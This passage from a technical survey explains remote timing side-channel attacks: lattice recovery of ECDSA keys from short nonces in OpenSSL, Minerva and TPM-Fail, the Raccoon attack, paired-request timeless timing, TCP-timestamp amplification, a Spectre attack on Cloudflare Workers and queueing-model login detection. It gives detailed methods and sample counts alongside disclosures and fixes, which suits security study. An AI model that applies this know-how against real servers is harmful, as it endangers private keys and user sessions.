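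For a long-term key, this reveals only the key's length, however often the attacker measures. The leak becomes dangerous when a server keeps producing new secret numbers that are all mathematically tied to one fixed secret, as it does when signing and as it did in some key exchanges.

### From short nonces to the private key

Many TLS servers sign their handshakes with ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. It is possible to add points on such a curve, and *kG* means a fixed public point *G* added to itself *k* times. Computing *kG* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to get *k* back from the result. Another public number, *n*, is the order of *G*, which means that *nG* is the curve's equivalent of zero. To sign a message whose hash is *h* with the private key *d*, the signer does the following:

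1. Pick a random nonce *k* between 1 and *n* − 1.
2. Compute *kG* and let *r* be its *x*-coordinate modulo *n*.
3. Compute *s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *dr*) mod *n*.

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Step 2 takes most of the time. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can solve the last equation for *d*. An attacker who knows only that *k* is short can rearrange it to

*k* = (*td* + *u*) mod *n*

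where *t* = *s*<sup>−1</sup>*r* and *u* = *s*<sup>−1</sup>*h* are values the attacker can calculate from the signature. Each fast signature thus gives a hint: multiplying *d* by a known number and adding another leaves an unusually small remainder. Finding *d* from many such hints is the hidden number problem, which Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan posed in 1996. Nick Howgrave-Graham and Nigel Smart used it against signatures in 2001.

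A small example shows why the hints are enough to find *d*. Suppose *n* is 101 and every *u* is zero, and the attacker learns that 11*d*, 41*d* and 3*d* all leave remainders of 12 or less when divided by *n*. The first hint leaves 12 possible values of *d*. The second reduces them to 10, 37, 47 and 74, and the third leaves only 37.

With 256-bit numbers, there are too many candidates to list, so attackers use a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The grid consists of all sums of whole-number multiples of a few starting vectors. The attacker builds these vectors from *n* and the values of *t* and *u* so that one grid point has the unknown nonces as its coordinates. Because the nonces are short, this point is unusually close to the origin. With enough hints, it is probably the closest point other than the origin itself. The LLL and BKZ algorithms replace the starting vectors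 with shorter ones that produce the same grid, and often find this point in the process. The attacker then reads off *d* and checks it against the public key.

### How many signatures this takes

Among 8,192 random nonces, about 32 begin with eight zero bits. Each of these supplies eight bits of information about the key, and 32 × 8 = 256, so 32 is the theoretical minimum for a 256-bit key. In practice the attacker needs some margin, because LLL and BKZ find short vectors but not always the shortest. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, measured how much, using accurate local timings:

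| Leading zero bits | Theoretical minimum | Short nonces used | Success rate | Signatures to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 78 | 92% | About 1,250 |
| 8 | 32 | 35 | 100% | About 9,000 |
| 12 | 22 | 23 | 100% | About 94,000 |

Shorter nonces make the lattice smaller, but each additional leading zero bit halves the number of signatures the attacker can expect to use. If the attacker can reliably recognise nonces with four leading zero bits, using those takes the least work.

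An attacker can also combine signatures that leak a little information with ones that leak more. Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues calculated in *Minerva* that a random signature contributes three quarters of a bit on average if the attacker uses every nonce with at least two leading zero bits. At that rate, 342 signatures could be enough to recover a 256-bit key.

All of these counts assume that the attacker judges the nonce lengths correctly. If a nonce is shorter than the attacker thinks, the hint is still true, and the attacker only misses some information. If it is longer, the hint is false, the point that contains the real nonces is no longer as short as it should be, and the calculation will probably fail. The failure doesn't show which hint was wrong, whereas an attacker who recovers an RSA key bit by bit can notice a mistake and go back.

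### One sample per nonce

Brumley and Boneh could repeat their RSA measurements because the key and the ciphertext stayed the same. An ECDSA signer picks a new nonce for every signature, so the attacker can time each nonce only once and can't average away the jitter.

However, the attacker doesn't need to know the length of any particular nonce. They can collect thousands of signatures and keep only the fastest few dozen. If jitter delays the reply for a short nonce, the attacker loses one useful signature. A long nonce with an unusually quick reply is more harmful to the attack, but this is less common because network delays have a long tail of slow replies and no similar tail of fast ones.

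The number of signatures is therefore

(hints the lattice needs) × 2<sup>zero bits</sup> ÷ (share of the short nonces that the filter keeps)

which usually comes to thousands rather than the million or more that the RSA attack took. The disadvantage is that the timing signal has to show up in a single sample. Against RSA, an attacker facing ten times the noise could take a hundred times as many samples. Here a stricter filter helps up to a point, but once jitter regularly makes long nonces look like the shortest ones, collecting more signatures doesn't solve the problem.

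The exception is signers that derive the nonce from the message and the key, to avoid depending on random numbers. Jančár and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets such a signer to sign the same message repeatedly can average the timings. A TLS handshake doesn't normally allow this, because the signed data include a fresh random value from the server.

### OpenSSL's ladder in 2011

Billy Bob Brumley and Nicola Tuveri (2011), in *Remote Timing Attacks are Still Practical*, attacked OpenSSL's ECDSA code for binary curves, a family of elliptic curves whose arithmetic suits computer hardware. OpenSSL computed *kG* with Montgomery's ladder, which performs one point addition and one doubling for every bit of *k*, whether the bit is 0 or 1. Cryptographers valued this regularity as a possible protection against timing attacks. But OpenSSL started the ladder at the highest 1 bit of the nonce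 *k*, so every leading zero saved one step. Since all steps took about the same time, the total time was a clear indication of the number of steps.

The attacker opened TLS connections and measured the time from sending the first message to receiving the server's signed key-exchange message. By default, OpenSSL prepared its temporary key before any client connected, so the signature was the only long curve computation in that interval. The attacker kept the 64 fastest signatures and assumed that their nonces had at least seven leading zeros. On the 163-bit curve B-163, the first bit is practically always zero, so such a nonce reveals six bits. The theoretical minimum is therefore 27 signatures, and Brumley and Tuveri used 43. The table gives the average number of nonces among the 64 that had fewer than seven leading zeros.

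| Source of the signatures | 4,096 collected | 8,192 collected | 16,384 collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls to OpenSSL | 17.9 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| TLS server on the same machine | 17.1 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| TLS server through one switch | 19.4 | 9.0 | 11.8 |

To deal with wrong ones, the attacker picks 43 of the 64 at random, runs the lattice calculation and tries another 43 if it fails. If *e* of the 64 are wrong, the chance that a selection contains none of them is

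C(64 − *e*, 43) / C(64, 43)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is 33% for one wrong nonce, about 1 in 100 for four, 1 in 94,000 for nine and 1 in 11 million for twelve. The real odds are somewhat better, because the calculation occasionally succeeds despite a wrong nonce.

Brumley and Tuveri recovered keys from servers on the same machine and through the switch. Collecting 16,384 signatures took a few minutes. The lattice calculations for the network attack could take hours, though some finished in minutes, and an attacker can run them offline on many computers. In the network attack, the two machines were in the same room, and they chose times when the network was fairly quiet. Even so, going from 8,192 to 16,384 signatures made the selection worse, which suggests that the attack could tolerate little more jitter.

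Their fix adds *n* to the nonce, then adds it again if the sum still has no more bits than *n*. The result is always one bit longer than *n*, and the signature doesn't change because *nG* is zero. The additions take almost no time, and OpenSSL adopted the fix.

The repair covers only one step of ECDSA signing. In a later talk at an OpenSSL conference, Brumley said that inverting the nonce and multiplying by the private key can also leak. *Practical timing and SEMA on embedded OpenSSL's ECDSA* (Thillard, Rondepierre and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenSSL still had exploitable timing flaws, and from 2025 its developers published further advisories on signatures.

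### Minerva: five libraries and a smartcard

In 2019 Jančár and colleagues examined 13 cryptographic libraries and several families of smartcards and found that the same kind of leak was common. The libraries libgcrypt, MatrixSSL, Crypto++, wolfSSL and Java's SunEC all leaked the length of the nonce, and so did the Athena IDProtect card. In wolfSSL the leak was probably too small to exploit.

Some implementations started their loop at the highest 1 bit, as OpenSSL had. libgcrypt leaked even with a fixed number of steps. A fixed-length ladder adds and doubles the curve's zero point until it reaches the first 1 bit, and libgcrypt's formulas took a shortcut for that point, so the steps for leading zeros ran faster.

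All measurements were local. A program on a laptop timed libgcrypt, and a script timed the card through an ordinary reader. Each bit of the nonce changed libgcrypt's signing time by about 12.7 µs, against noise with a standard deviation of 17.2 µs. For the card, each bit changed the time by 372 µs, against 451 µs of noise. In both cases, one bit changed the signing time by less than the noise, but eight leading zeros changed it by about six standard deviations.

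Jančár and colleagues reduced the number of signatures needed mainly by better estimating how many zero bits each nonce began with. Earlier attackers had assumed the same number for every nonce they kept. But among 2,000 random nonces, about 125 should begin with at least four zeros and about eight with at least eight, so Jančár and colleagues sorted the signatures by duration and gave each the number of zeros expected for its rank. They also shifted the range of possible nonces to centre it on zero, which gains one bit per nonce.

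With these methods, the smallest number of signatures that produced a key was 500 for simulated data without noise, 1,200 for libgcrypt and 2,100 for the card. These are the lowest counts from a large set of trials, and an attacker who wanted a high chance of success would collect more. Collecting 1,200 signatures from libgcrypt takes about five seconds, at roughly 4 milliseconds each, and collecting 2,100 from the card takes about five minutes, at roughly 150 milliseconds each. A typical lattice calculation took seconds to minutes.

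A remote attack on libgcrypt seems plausible on a local network, since eight leading zero bits save about 0.1 ms. Over the Internet, single samples would often be too noisy.

The libraries' developers fixed the leaks in newer versions. Jančár and colleagues recommend curve formulas that treat the zero point like any other, although these take about 1.4 times as long to compute. They also recommend Brumley and Tuveri's longer nonce as a backup. Athena's cards are no longer in production, but those already in use remain vulnerable because they can rarely be updated.

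### TPM-Fail: a VPN server's key over a local network

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds keys apart from the main processor, so that even an attacker who controls the operating system can't read them. It may be a separate chip or, in many Intel computers, firmware on a small auxiliary processor. Moghimi and colleagues found that Intel's firmware TPM and a TPM chip from STMicroelectronics leaked the nonce's length. The chip had a security certificate that explicitly required resistance to timing attacks.

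TPMs are slow, which makes their timing signals large. Intel's TPM took about 130 ms to sign and seemed to process the nonce four bits at a time, skipping any leading groups that were all zeros. Each skipped group shortened signing by about 1.1 ms (4 million cycles of the computer's 3.6 GHz processor), nearly 2,000 times the signal in Lucky Thirteen. On the STMicroelectronics chip, each leading zero bit shortened signing by roughly 0.1 ms.

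| Attacker's position | TPM | Signatures | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine, with administrator rights | STMicroelectronics | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Same machine, with administrator rights | Intel | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Same machine, ordinary user | Intel | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Local network, simple test server | Intel | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Local network, VPN server | Intel | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

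The figure for the test server assumes that the filter catches every nonce with four leading zeros, while the figures for the ordinary user and the VPN allow for some being missed. The table therefore doesn't prove that the network attacker had an advantage over the local user.

For the VPN experiment, Moghimi and colleagues connected a malicious client to a server through a single gigabit switch. The server ran strongSwan, a widely used open-source VPN program, and used Intel's TPM to prove its identity. The client completed the first exchange of the handshake, started a timer and sent the second request. The server's TPM then signed data that included a random value from the client. The client recorded the signature and the response time, dropped the connection and began again. An eavesdropper couldn't have read the signatures, because the server encrypts them for the client.

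The separate peaks in local timings blurred together over the network, so Moghimi and colleagues kept only replies in a narrow, fast range. This left 153 of an expected 774 nonces with eight leading zeros. The lattice attack needed 34 such nonces, and about one nonce in 256 has eight leading zeros, so the attack would need 34 × 256 × 774/153, or about 44,000 signatures. Collecting them at 139 signatures a minute would take 5 hours and 16 minutes. Both figures are scaled down from a larger set of about 198,000 signatures, which the researchers used to recover the key. With four leading zeros, the filter had to discard so many replies that the estimate rose to 71,000 signatures. An attacker with the key can impersonate the VPN server.

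Nobody tried this over the Internet. Eight leading zero bits save 2.2 ms, almost three times the standard deviation of 780 µs reported between Israel and Michigan, so distance alone might not have prevented it. But only one nonce in 256 has eight leading zeros, so even rare fast replies for long nonces would spoil many selections.

Moghimi and colleagues reported the Intel flaw in February 2019, and Intel released a firmware update that November. STMicroelectronics produced a new version of its chip, which resisted the attack when Moghimi's team tested it in September. Jančár and colleagues later applied their own methods to the timings from the old chip and found the key with as few as 900 signatures, though the success rate improved substantially only at 2,000.

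### Raccoon: the secret of one recorded connection

The attacks on ECDSA reveal a server's long-term signing key. In *Raccoon Attack*, Merget, Brinkmann and colleagues (2021) instead described how to find the shared secret of a single TLS connection, which lets the attacker decrypt a recording of that connection. They disclosed the flaw in September 2020.

In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the client picks a secret *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*, where *g* and *p* are public. The server picks *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. Both can then compute the shared secret *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod *p*. Up to version 1.2, TLS required both sides to remove any leading zero bytes from this secret before hashing it into encryption keys, so the attack applied to the protocol itself and not just to careless programs.

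The time difference depends on the length of *p*. Merget and colleagues tested OpenSSL with a 1032-bit *p*, which takes up 129 bytes. With SHA-384, a secret longer than 128 bytes must be hashed before it is used in the key calculation. If the secret's first byte is zero, the server skips this extra hash and answers sooner. The difference is about two hash compressions, similar to the one in Lucky Thirteen.

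The attacker records the victim's handshake and then connects to the same server many times. Each time, the attacker picks a number *r* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup>*g*<sup>*r*</sup> as the client's value. The server computes

(*g*<sup>*a*</sup>*g*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> = *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> · (*g*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*r*</sup> mod *p*

The attacker knows the second factor because the server sent *g*<sup>*b*</sup> openly. A fast reply means the victim's secret, multiplied by a known number, begins with eight zero bits. This is the hidden number problem again, but the attack works only if the server uses the same *b* for the victim's connection and all of the attacker's. If the server picks a new *b* each time, as it should, the hints are about unrelated secrets.

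Reusing *b* also lets the attacker send the same value repeatedly, which is necessary because the signal is so small. Merget and colleagues planned two rounds of measurement. In the first, the attacker takes 200 samples for each of 55,000 values of *r*. This test wrongly accepts 10% of the values that don't produce a leading zero byte and misses about 10% of those that do. The attacker then measures each of the roughly 5,700 accepted values another 2,000 times, which leaves about 192 correct values and, on average, half a wrong one. The total is 22.34 million samples, around 500 times as many as the VPN attack. At 100 handshakes a second, this would take two and a half days, and the server would have to keep the same *b* throughout.

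These error rates come from 200,000 recorded handshakes between two machines joined directly by a gigabit link. The attacker's network card timestamped packets in hardware. To compare sets of samples, Merget and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which Crosby and colleagues had found inferior to the box test. Here it did much better than the box test, and Merget and colleagues couldn't explain why. The direct link may have produced fewer late replies, which hamper a test that uses all the samples.

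Merget and colleagues tested the lattice calculation separately, with simulated hints. For a 1036-bit *p*, 180 hints were enough, and the calculation took about 100 minutes on average, according to the corrected times in their *Errata Slip #1*. With eight-bit hints, they couldn't solve the problem for the more common 2048-bit size. They showed that each part of the attack was feasible, but did not report using timings to decrypt a real connection.

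The necessary conditions were also rare. In a scan of 100,000 popular websites, 3,333 reused their Diffie-Hellman keys, but all of these used standard sizes of *p*, for which a time difference would require far more leading zeros than a secret is likely to have. None of the 277 servers with unusual sizes reused a key, so by these figures no scanned server was open to the timing attack. But 87 servers revealed directly whether the secret began with a zero byte, for example by whether they sent one error message or two, and 84 of them reused keys. Merget and colleagues traced most of these to products from the company F5, which released a patch.

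Merget and colleagues call the attack "generally hard to exploit". According to their website, as quoted by SecurityWeek, the attacker must be close to the server and have observed the original connection, and the server must reuse keys.

The simplest repair is to stop reusing keys, and OpenSSL had already stopped doing so by default in 2016. As a further precaution against Raccoon, OpenSSL's developers moved the remaining vulnerable options to a list of weak ciphers. Mozilla had already planned to remove this form of Diffie-Hellman from Firefox and did so before the flaw became public. TLS 1.3 keeps the leading zeros, so the secret always has the same length.

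## 2014 to 2026: Comparing reply order, amplifying signals and modelling server load

The Raccoon attack would need millions of samples because its timing signal is so small. Web applications often have larger signals. Morgan and Morgan timed some common operations in Python. Hashing a short string took about 6 µs, querying a small database on disk 46 µs, and opening and reading a one-byte file 83 µs. A login page that does such work only for existing users may therefore reveal which accounts exist through a difference of tens of microseconds. From 2014 on, security testers built tools to detect such differences, and researchers later found ways to cancel network jitter instead of averaging it out.

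### Testing tools of 2014 and 2015

In *TimeTrial*, Mayer and Sandin (2014) presented a tool that times web requests and compares the timings using the box test, which checks whether low-percentile intervals of two sets of samples overlap. They tried it on a server with an adjustable delay.

| Connection | Smallest difference detected | Samples of each request |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine | 30 ns | 1 million |
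| Local network | 100 ns | 1 million |
| Two rented servers in one Amazon cloud zone | 100 ns | 100,000 |
| Internet | 1 µs | 100,000 |

The first two rows would have needed fewer samples. The third shows that an attacker who rents a server in the target's data centre is about as well placed as one on the target's local network. The Internet figure is less certain because Mayer and Sandin sent all the requests of one kind before any of the other, and the quality of the connection changed while they measured.

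Morgan and Morgan avoided this problem by sending requests in pairs. Their best filter for the differences within pairs was usually the midsummary, the average of two percentiles equally far above and below the median. On a local network, it detected a difference of 5 µs with 894 pairs, while the box test was wrong 21% of the time even with 20,000. Detecting 1 µs took about 17,000 pairs, and 200 ns could not be detected. Over the Internet, no method had an error rate below 5% with 20,000 pairs, even for 25 µs. Morgan and Morgan had a fifth as many samples as Mayer and Sandin, but that should only have raised the detectable difference from 1 µs to about 2.2 µs, so Mayer and Sandin's Internet result was probably optimistic.

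### Two requests in one packet

In 2020, Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, in *Timeless Timing Attacks*, described an attack that network jitter doesn't affect:

1. The attacker puts two requests, A and B, into a single network packet. Any delay on the way to the server is the same for both.
2. The server processes both requests at once, usually on different processor cores, and sends each reply as soon as it is ready.
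3. The attacker notes which reply the server sent first. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, numbers the data on a connection, so delays on the way back can't hide the order.

The attacker doesn't need a clock. If A and B have processing times *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub>, the server's own jitter adds *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, and the server starts A earlier by a short time *d*, then A finishes last when

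*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub> > *d* + *s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>

The head start *d* exists because the server decrypts the first request before the second. In tests with two identical requests, the replies nearly always came back in the same order. Van Goethem and colleagues corrected this by adding 40 dummy parameters to the first request's web address, which took the server about as long to read as the second request took to decrypt.

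The attack also needs a protocol that lets a server send each reply as soon as it is ready. With HTTP/1.1, for many years the standard web protocol, a server returns the replies on a connection in the order of the requests, so their order reveals nothing. HTTP/2 lets a client send many requests over one connection and receive each reply when it is ready. It also compresses request headers to about 100 to 150 bytes, so two requests easily fit in one packet. Sending two HTTP/1.1 requests at the same moment over separate connections works poorly because the network delays each packet differently. When Van Goethem and colleagues tried this, they needed about six times as many requests as with ordinary timing to detect a 50 µs difference.

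Each pair tells the attacker only which request finished first, and the server's jitter often reverses the order. Suppose that two equal requests finish in either order half the time, but if A is slower, its reply comes last 60% of the time. For a 5% chance of each kind of error, the number of pairs *n* must satisfy

0.6 − 0.5 = 1.645 × (√(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.6 × 0.4)) / √*n*

which gives about 265 pairs. The attacker concludes that A is slower if its reply comes last in at least 146 of them. If A came last only 51% of the time, the attacker would need about 27,000 pairs.

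Van Goethem and colleagues tested the method by sending requests from Belgium to nine cloud servers in Europe, the eastern United States and South-East Asia, all running the nginx web server. The table shows how many request pairs, or single requests for ordinary timing, they needed for 95% accuracy. A dash means 100,000 were not enough.

| Difference | Pairs in one packet, Internet | Ordinary, within Europe | Ordinary, Europe to eastern US | Ordinary, same data centre | Ordinary, same machine |
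|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ns | 39,342 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 µs | 466 | – | – | 3,052 | 856 |
| 10 µs | 11 | 23,220 | – | 126 | 20 |
| 50 µs | 6 | 333 | 4,492 | 20 | 14 |

Within Europe, the smallest detectable difference fell from 10 µs to 100 ns. The number of requests needed to detect a difference of 10 µs fell about a thousandfold, from 23,220 to 22. The square rule still roughly holds, since detecting a difference of 100 ns took 84 times as many pairs as detecting one of 1 µs, close to the expected factor of 100.

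The comparison makes ordinary timing look somewhat weaker than it is, because the ordinary results all use the box test. Kario's later paired tests detected far smaller differences, though with many more measurements. The dashes therefore mark differences that are impractical to detect with 100,000 requests but may be detectable with more.

Jitter inside the server still matters. Apache does more work per request than nginx, and detecting a 10 µs difference with it took 980 pairs instead of 11. The smallest detectable difference with Apache was 500 ns. The test page only waited for a set time, so a real application would add more noise.

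Van Goethem and colleagues found a real target in HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies. Searches of a company's private reports took longer if they found something. A malicious page could make a manager's browser run such searches and learn which words appeared in reports of unfixed flaws. The page can't build packets itself, but it can start a large upload that makes the browser's computer hold back the next two small requests and send them together. Fewer than 20 pairs of requests showed whether a search had any results. Others had already reported the leak, but HackerOne paid only for this report because it was the first to demonstrate a feasible attack.

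### Live websites in 2024

In *Listen to the whispers* (2024), Kettle tried timing attacks on 30,000 live websites whose owners invite reports of security flaws. With paired requests, Kettle exploited timing differences as small as 0.2 ms, compared with 30 ms previously.

Dummy parameters were a poor way to remove the first request's head start because the right number depended on the server's software and spare capacity, and on one test system it changed within ten minutes. Kettle instead sent most of both requests in advance and completed them with one tiny final packet, which leaves the server little to decrypt when it arrives. Some servers start work before a request is complete, so Kettle also sent the headers of both requests in one packet.

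One scan sent up to 50 pairs of requests per test and reported a difference if the same request finished first in at least 80% of them. With 50 pairs, it would report a difference between two equal requests by chance in about one test in 42,000. But if one request tended to finish last 60% of the time, the scan would report that difference in only about one test in 450. The rule suits a quick search of many websites for signals well above the server's noise, but it misses smaller signals that an attacker could confirm by sending more pairs.

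The 0.2 ms difference appeared on a site that answered slightly faster when a request contained malformed data. Kettle guessed that the data had broken an error-logging component, but found no way to exploit it. Many of the more useful findings had signals of several milliseconds or more. For instance, some servers looked up a domain name that Kettle had put in a request header, which showed that they trusted a header anyone could forge.

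A difference of 0.2 ms is 2,000 times the smallest that Van Goethem and colleagues detected. The gap is partly due to Kettle's aim of testing each site quickly and partly due to server noise from sources such as other users, databases and other virtual machines on the same hardware. Kettle declined to name a general limit because this noise varies so much between targets. A familiar method of guessing password-reset codes failed. It guesses one character at a time from how long the server takes to compare the code. Each matching character adds about 5 ns, which is 40,000 times smaller than 0.2 ms, so by the square rule detecting this would take 1.6 billion times as many samples.

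### Reading the server's own clock

An attacker can also avoid network jitter by using times that the server supplies. Many computers put a timestamp on every TCP packet they send. A server usually sends one packet to acknowledge a request and another with the reply, and the difference between their timestamps is roughly the processing time.

Morgan and Morgan tried this in 2015 and got error rates near 40%, because most of these clocks advanced only once every 1 to 5 ms. With a 1 ms clock, an operation that takes 0.1 ms spans a tick one time in ten. The average over many samples is correct, but a single reading has a standard deviation of 0.3 ms, which is comparable to the jitter of an Internet connection.

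Vanderlinden and colleagues solved this problem in 2026 by sending a server several identical requests to process in turn. This amplifies the signal, much as AlFardan and Paterson's trains of DTLS packets did. The attacker measures from the first acknowledgement to the last reply, so the signal grows with the number of requests while the clock's rounding error stays about the same. Compared with measuring ordinary response times, the method detected timing differences 5 to 33 times smaller and needed between a fifth and a fiftieth of the requests. Newer versions of Linux can also use microsecond timestamps, which nearly eliminate the rounding error.

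About 88% of the web servers surveyed were potentially susceptible. The method doesn't depend on HTTP/2 or on processing two requests at once. Several machines can share the measuring and combine their results, since the route to the server no longer matters. This helps an attacker get around limits on requests per client.

### Amplification inside Cloudflare Workers

In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) amplified a timing difference of nanoseconds until they could measure it in milliseconds. They attacked Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' small programs on machines close to those customers' users. Programs from thousands of customers share one process, and the JavaScript engine is supposed to keep them apart.

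The attack uses Spectre, a weakness in how processors guess which instructions come next and start on them early. A processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but the data it loaded remain in the cache. An attacker's program can cause a wrong guess that accesses another customer's memory, then learn a secret bit by checking whether a particular cache entry is still there.

This attacker runs code in the same process as the victim, a much stronger position than a remote client has. The attacker needs the network only because Cloudflare stops a program's clock while it computes. The attacker's program therefore sends a message to an outside timer before and after each operation, and the timer reports the interval. One timer ran on the same machine as the attacker's program and another about 1,200 km away. For a delay of 0.5 ms, their measurements had standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.32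 ms respectively. The closer timer was slightly more precise, but neither could detect a single cache miss.

An earlier attack had repeated the whole leak 250,000 times for each bit and extracted 120 bits an hour. Schwarzl and colleagues instead amplified the timing difference from each leak. When a cache set is full, the processor follows a fixed rule to decide which entry to replace. The right sequence of memory accesses exploits this rule so that one displaced entry causes a long series of further misses. Operating system interrupts end the series after about 400 µs, so the program sets it up again and repeats it, 25 times per measurement in the fastest tests. With more repetitions, the attacker can make the total difference as large as necessary, but each measurement takes longer.

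Over 28 hours on Cloudflare's live system, the median difference was 1.17 ms. For a signal of that size and jitter of 0.5 to 1.5 ms, the formula for averages gives 4 to 36 samples, close to the 5 to 40 the researchers found sufficient. The attack leaked up to 12 bits a second with about 99% accuracy, 360 times the earlier rate. The researchers used it to extract a login token from their own victim program.

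Schwarzl and colleagues measured those speeds under favourable conditions, running the tests at night with the processor 10 to 25% busy and keeping both programs on a chosen machine. More attempts failed at busier times. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the attack against its customers.

Cloudflare's software already looked for Spectre attacks and moved suspicious programs into a separate process, but only after they had finished. The researchers kept their program running for between 5 and more than 20 hours. Cloudflare has since improved the detection and made two larger repairs. It replaced many full memory addresses in the JavaScript engine with offsets that can't point outside a limited region. It also assigned hardware protection keys to customers' memory, so that a program can't read memory with a different key. Only about 12 keys are usable, and assigning them at random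 would block around 92% of the forbidden reads, so Cloudflare makes sure that nearby regions never share a key. None of these repairs removes the timer, because a program that is allowed to contact other computers can always get the time from one of them.

### Modelling the server's load

Cancelling network jitter still leaves the delays that other users cause on the server. Bozzolan and colleagues model these with queueing theory. They distinguish a request's service time, which is how long it would take if the server had nothing else to do, from the longer time it takes on a busy server. In their model, called processor sharing, the server divides its capacity equally among all current requests. A request with two others beside it runs at a third of full speed. If the load *ρ* is the fraction of capacity in use, a request with service time *η* takes on average

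*η* / (1 − *ρ*)

A higher load therefore increases the difference between a fast request and a slow one, which seems to help the attacker. But it increases the variation even more, because the number of competing requests fluctuates. For requests that are short compared with the server's other work, this number barely changes while the server processes them, and its standard deviation is √*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*). Here are the results for service times of exactly 10 and 15 ms:

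| Load | Average times | Difference | Standard deviation for the 10 ms request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.7 and 25.0 ms | 8.3 ms | 10.5 ms |
| 0.7 | 33.3 and 50.0 ms | 16.7 ms | 27.9 ms |

When the server's load rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the timing difference doubles but the standard deviation grows by a factor of 2.6, so the attacker needs about 1.75 times as many independent samples. For requests much longer than the others, the attacker needs 3.5 times as many. In Bozzolan and colleagues' WordPress test, 100 observations at a load of 0.7 were therefore worth only about 29 to 57 at 0.4. They were probably worth less in practice, because a longer queue takes more time to clear, so successive samples resemble each other.

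The attack uses the model in reverse, to find out from a victim's response times whether the victim is logged in:

1. The attacker times logged-in and logged-out requests with their own account at various times of day, subtracts an estimate of the network's delay, and takes the quietest period as a measure of the service times.
2. The attacker estimates the current load by timing more requests. If a request took 120 ms in the quietest period and now takes 200 ms, the load is 1 − 120/200 = 0.4.
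3. From the service times and the load, the model calculates how likely each response time is for each kind of request.
4. The victim's browser sends up to 20 requests, and the attacker updates the probability that the victim is logged in with Bayes' rule. The attacker gives an answer if either possibility reaches 90%, and otherwise abstains.

If each of six observed response times were 1.5 times as likely for a logged-in user as for a logged-out one, together they would raise the probability that the user is logged in from 50% to 92%.

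Bozzolan and colleagues examined 20 popular websites and found 13 that accepted logged-in requests from other sites. They made 16 attempts on each and compared their method with BakingTimer, a 2019 attack that uses *t*-tests.

| Result of 208 attempts | Queueing model | BakingTimer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 132 | 95 |
| Wrong | 32 | 10 |
| Abstained | 44 | 103 |

The new method gave more correct answers than BakingTimer, but only 80% of its answers were correct, compared with 90% of BakingTimer's. In the 59 cases where it answered and BakingTimer abstained, it was right 37 times, which is only moderately better than guessing. These numbers suggest that the extra answers made the method less reliable, although Bozzolan and colleagues argue that they didn't. At least 90% of the method's answers should also have been correct, so the probabilities it assigned to them were too high. A likely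 reason is that real websites don't behave exactly like one server with randomly arriving requests.

### Which methods work against cryptographic servers

The queueing model suits web pages that take hundreds of milliseconds. Bozzolan and colleagues allowed for measurement errors of 15 ms, thousands of times larger than most cryptographic timing signals.

Comparing reply order is precise enough for many of those signals, but most cryptographic protocols don't process two requests from one packet. A TCP connection carries only one TLS handshake at a time, and handshakes on separate connections normally arrive in separate packets, so an attacker needs something along the route to combine them. In the anonymity network Tor, the last relay before a website hosted inside the network may put data from two connections into one packet. Van Goethem and colleagues detected a difference of 1 µs through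 six relays with 43,848 pairs of requests, although the response times had a standard deviation of 32 ms. They suggested that VPNs might combine packets in a similar way, but didn't test this.

Van Goethem and colleagues also attacked EAP-pwd, a cryptographic login for Wi-Fi networks. The server converts the password into a point on an elliptic curve by trial and error, and the number of tries depends on the password and a random value. Since that value changes with every login, an attacker can't average repeated measurements. The researchers pretended to be two clients and made the Wi-Fi access point forward both logins to the server in one packet. The order of the replies showed which login had taken more tries, with an error rate below 0.4%.

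The server reveals the random values afterwards, so the attacker can calculate the number of tries for any candidate password and discard candidates that don't fit the observations. Each pair of logins rules out about a third of the remaining candidates. Around 40 pairs would be enough to find a password in a list of 14 million, and there is an 86% chance that all 40 observations are correct.

Reply order is less useful against ECDSA signatures. The lattice attack needs nonces known to be short, and the order only suggests which of two nonces is shorter.

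TCP timestamps are a more general threat to cryptographic servers because they work with any protocol that runs over TCP. Vanderlinden and colleagues used them to reproduce attacks on a TLS library and on OpenSSH. But amplification helps only if the repeated operations all leak in the same direction, as they do when a server repeatedly decrypts the same chosen number without blinding. If a server signs with a new nonce each time, the total time combines the effects of long and short nonces, so an attacker learns little about any one of them.

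## 1998 to 2026: RSA decryption times and the Marvin attack

Blinding hides which number a server is decrypting, but the server has to remove the blinding at the end to read the message. If the time taken by this step or a later check depends on the message, an attacker can still learn something. In *Everlasting ROBOT*, Kario (2023) found such leaks in five widely used cryptographic libraries and used two of the leaks to decrypt messages.

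The Marvin attack, named by Kario, is a timing version of an attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. It lets an attacker decrypt one recorded message, or forge one signature, at a time without obtaining the server's private key. In the older form of the TLS handshake, that message is the secret from which the client and server derive all the session's keys, so decrypting it exposes the whole recorded session.

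### How Bleichenbacher's attack narrows the range of a message

Before encrypting a message with RSA, the sender pads it to the length of the modulus *N*. TLS used the PKCS #1 v1.5 format for this. A padded block consists of, in order, a byte of value 0, a byte of value 2, at least eight random nonzero bytes, a 0 byte that marks the end of the padding, and the message.

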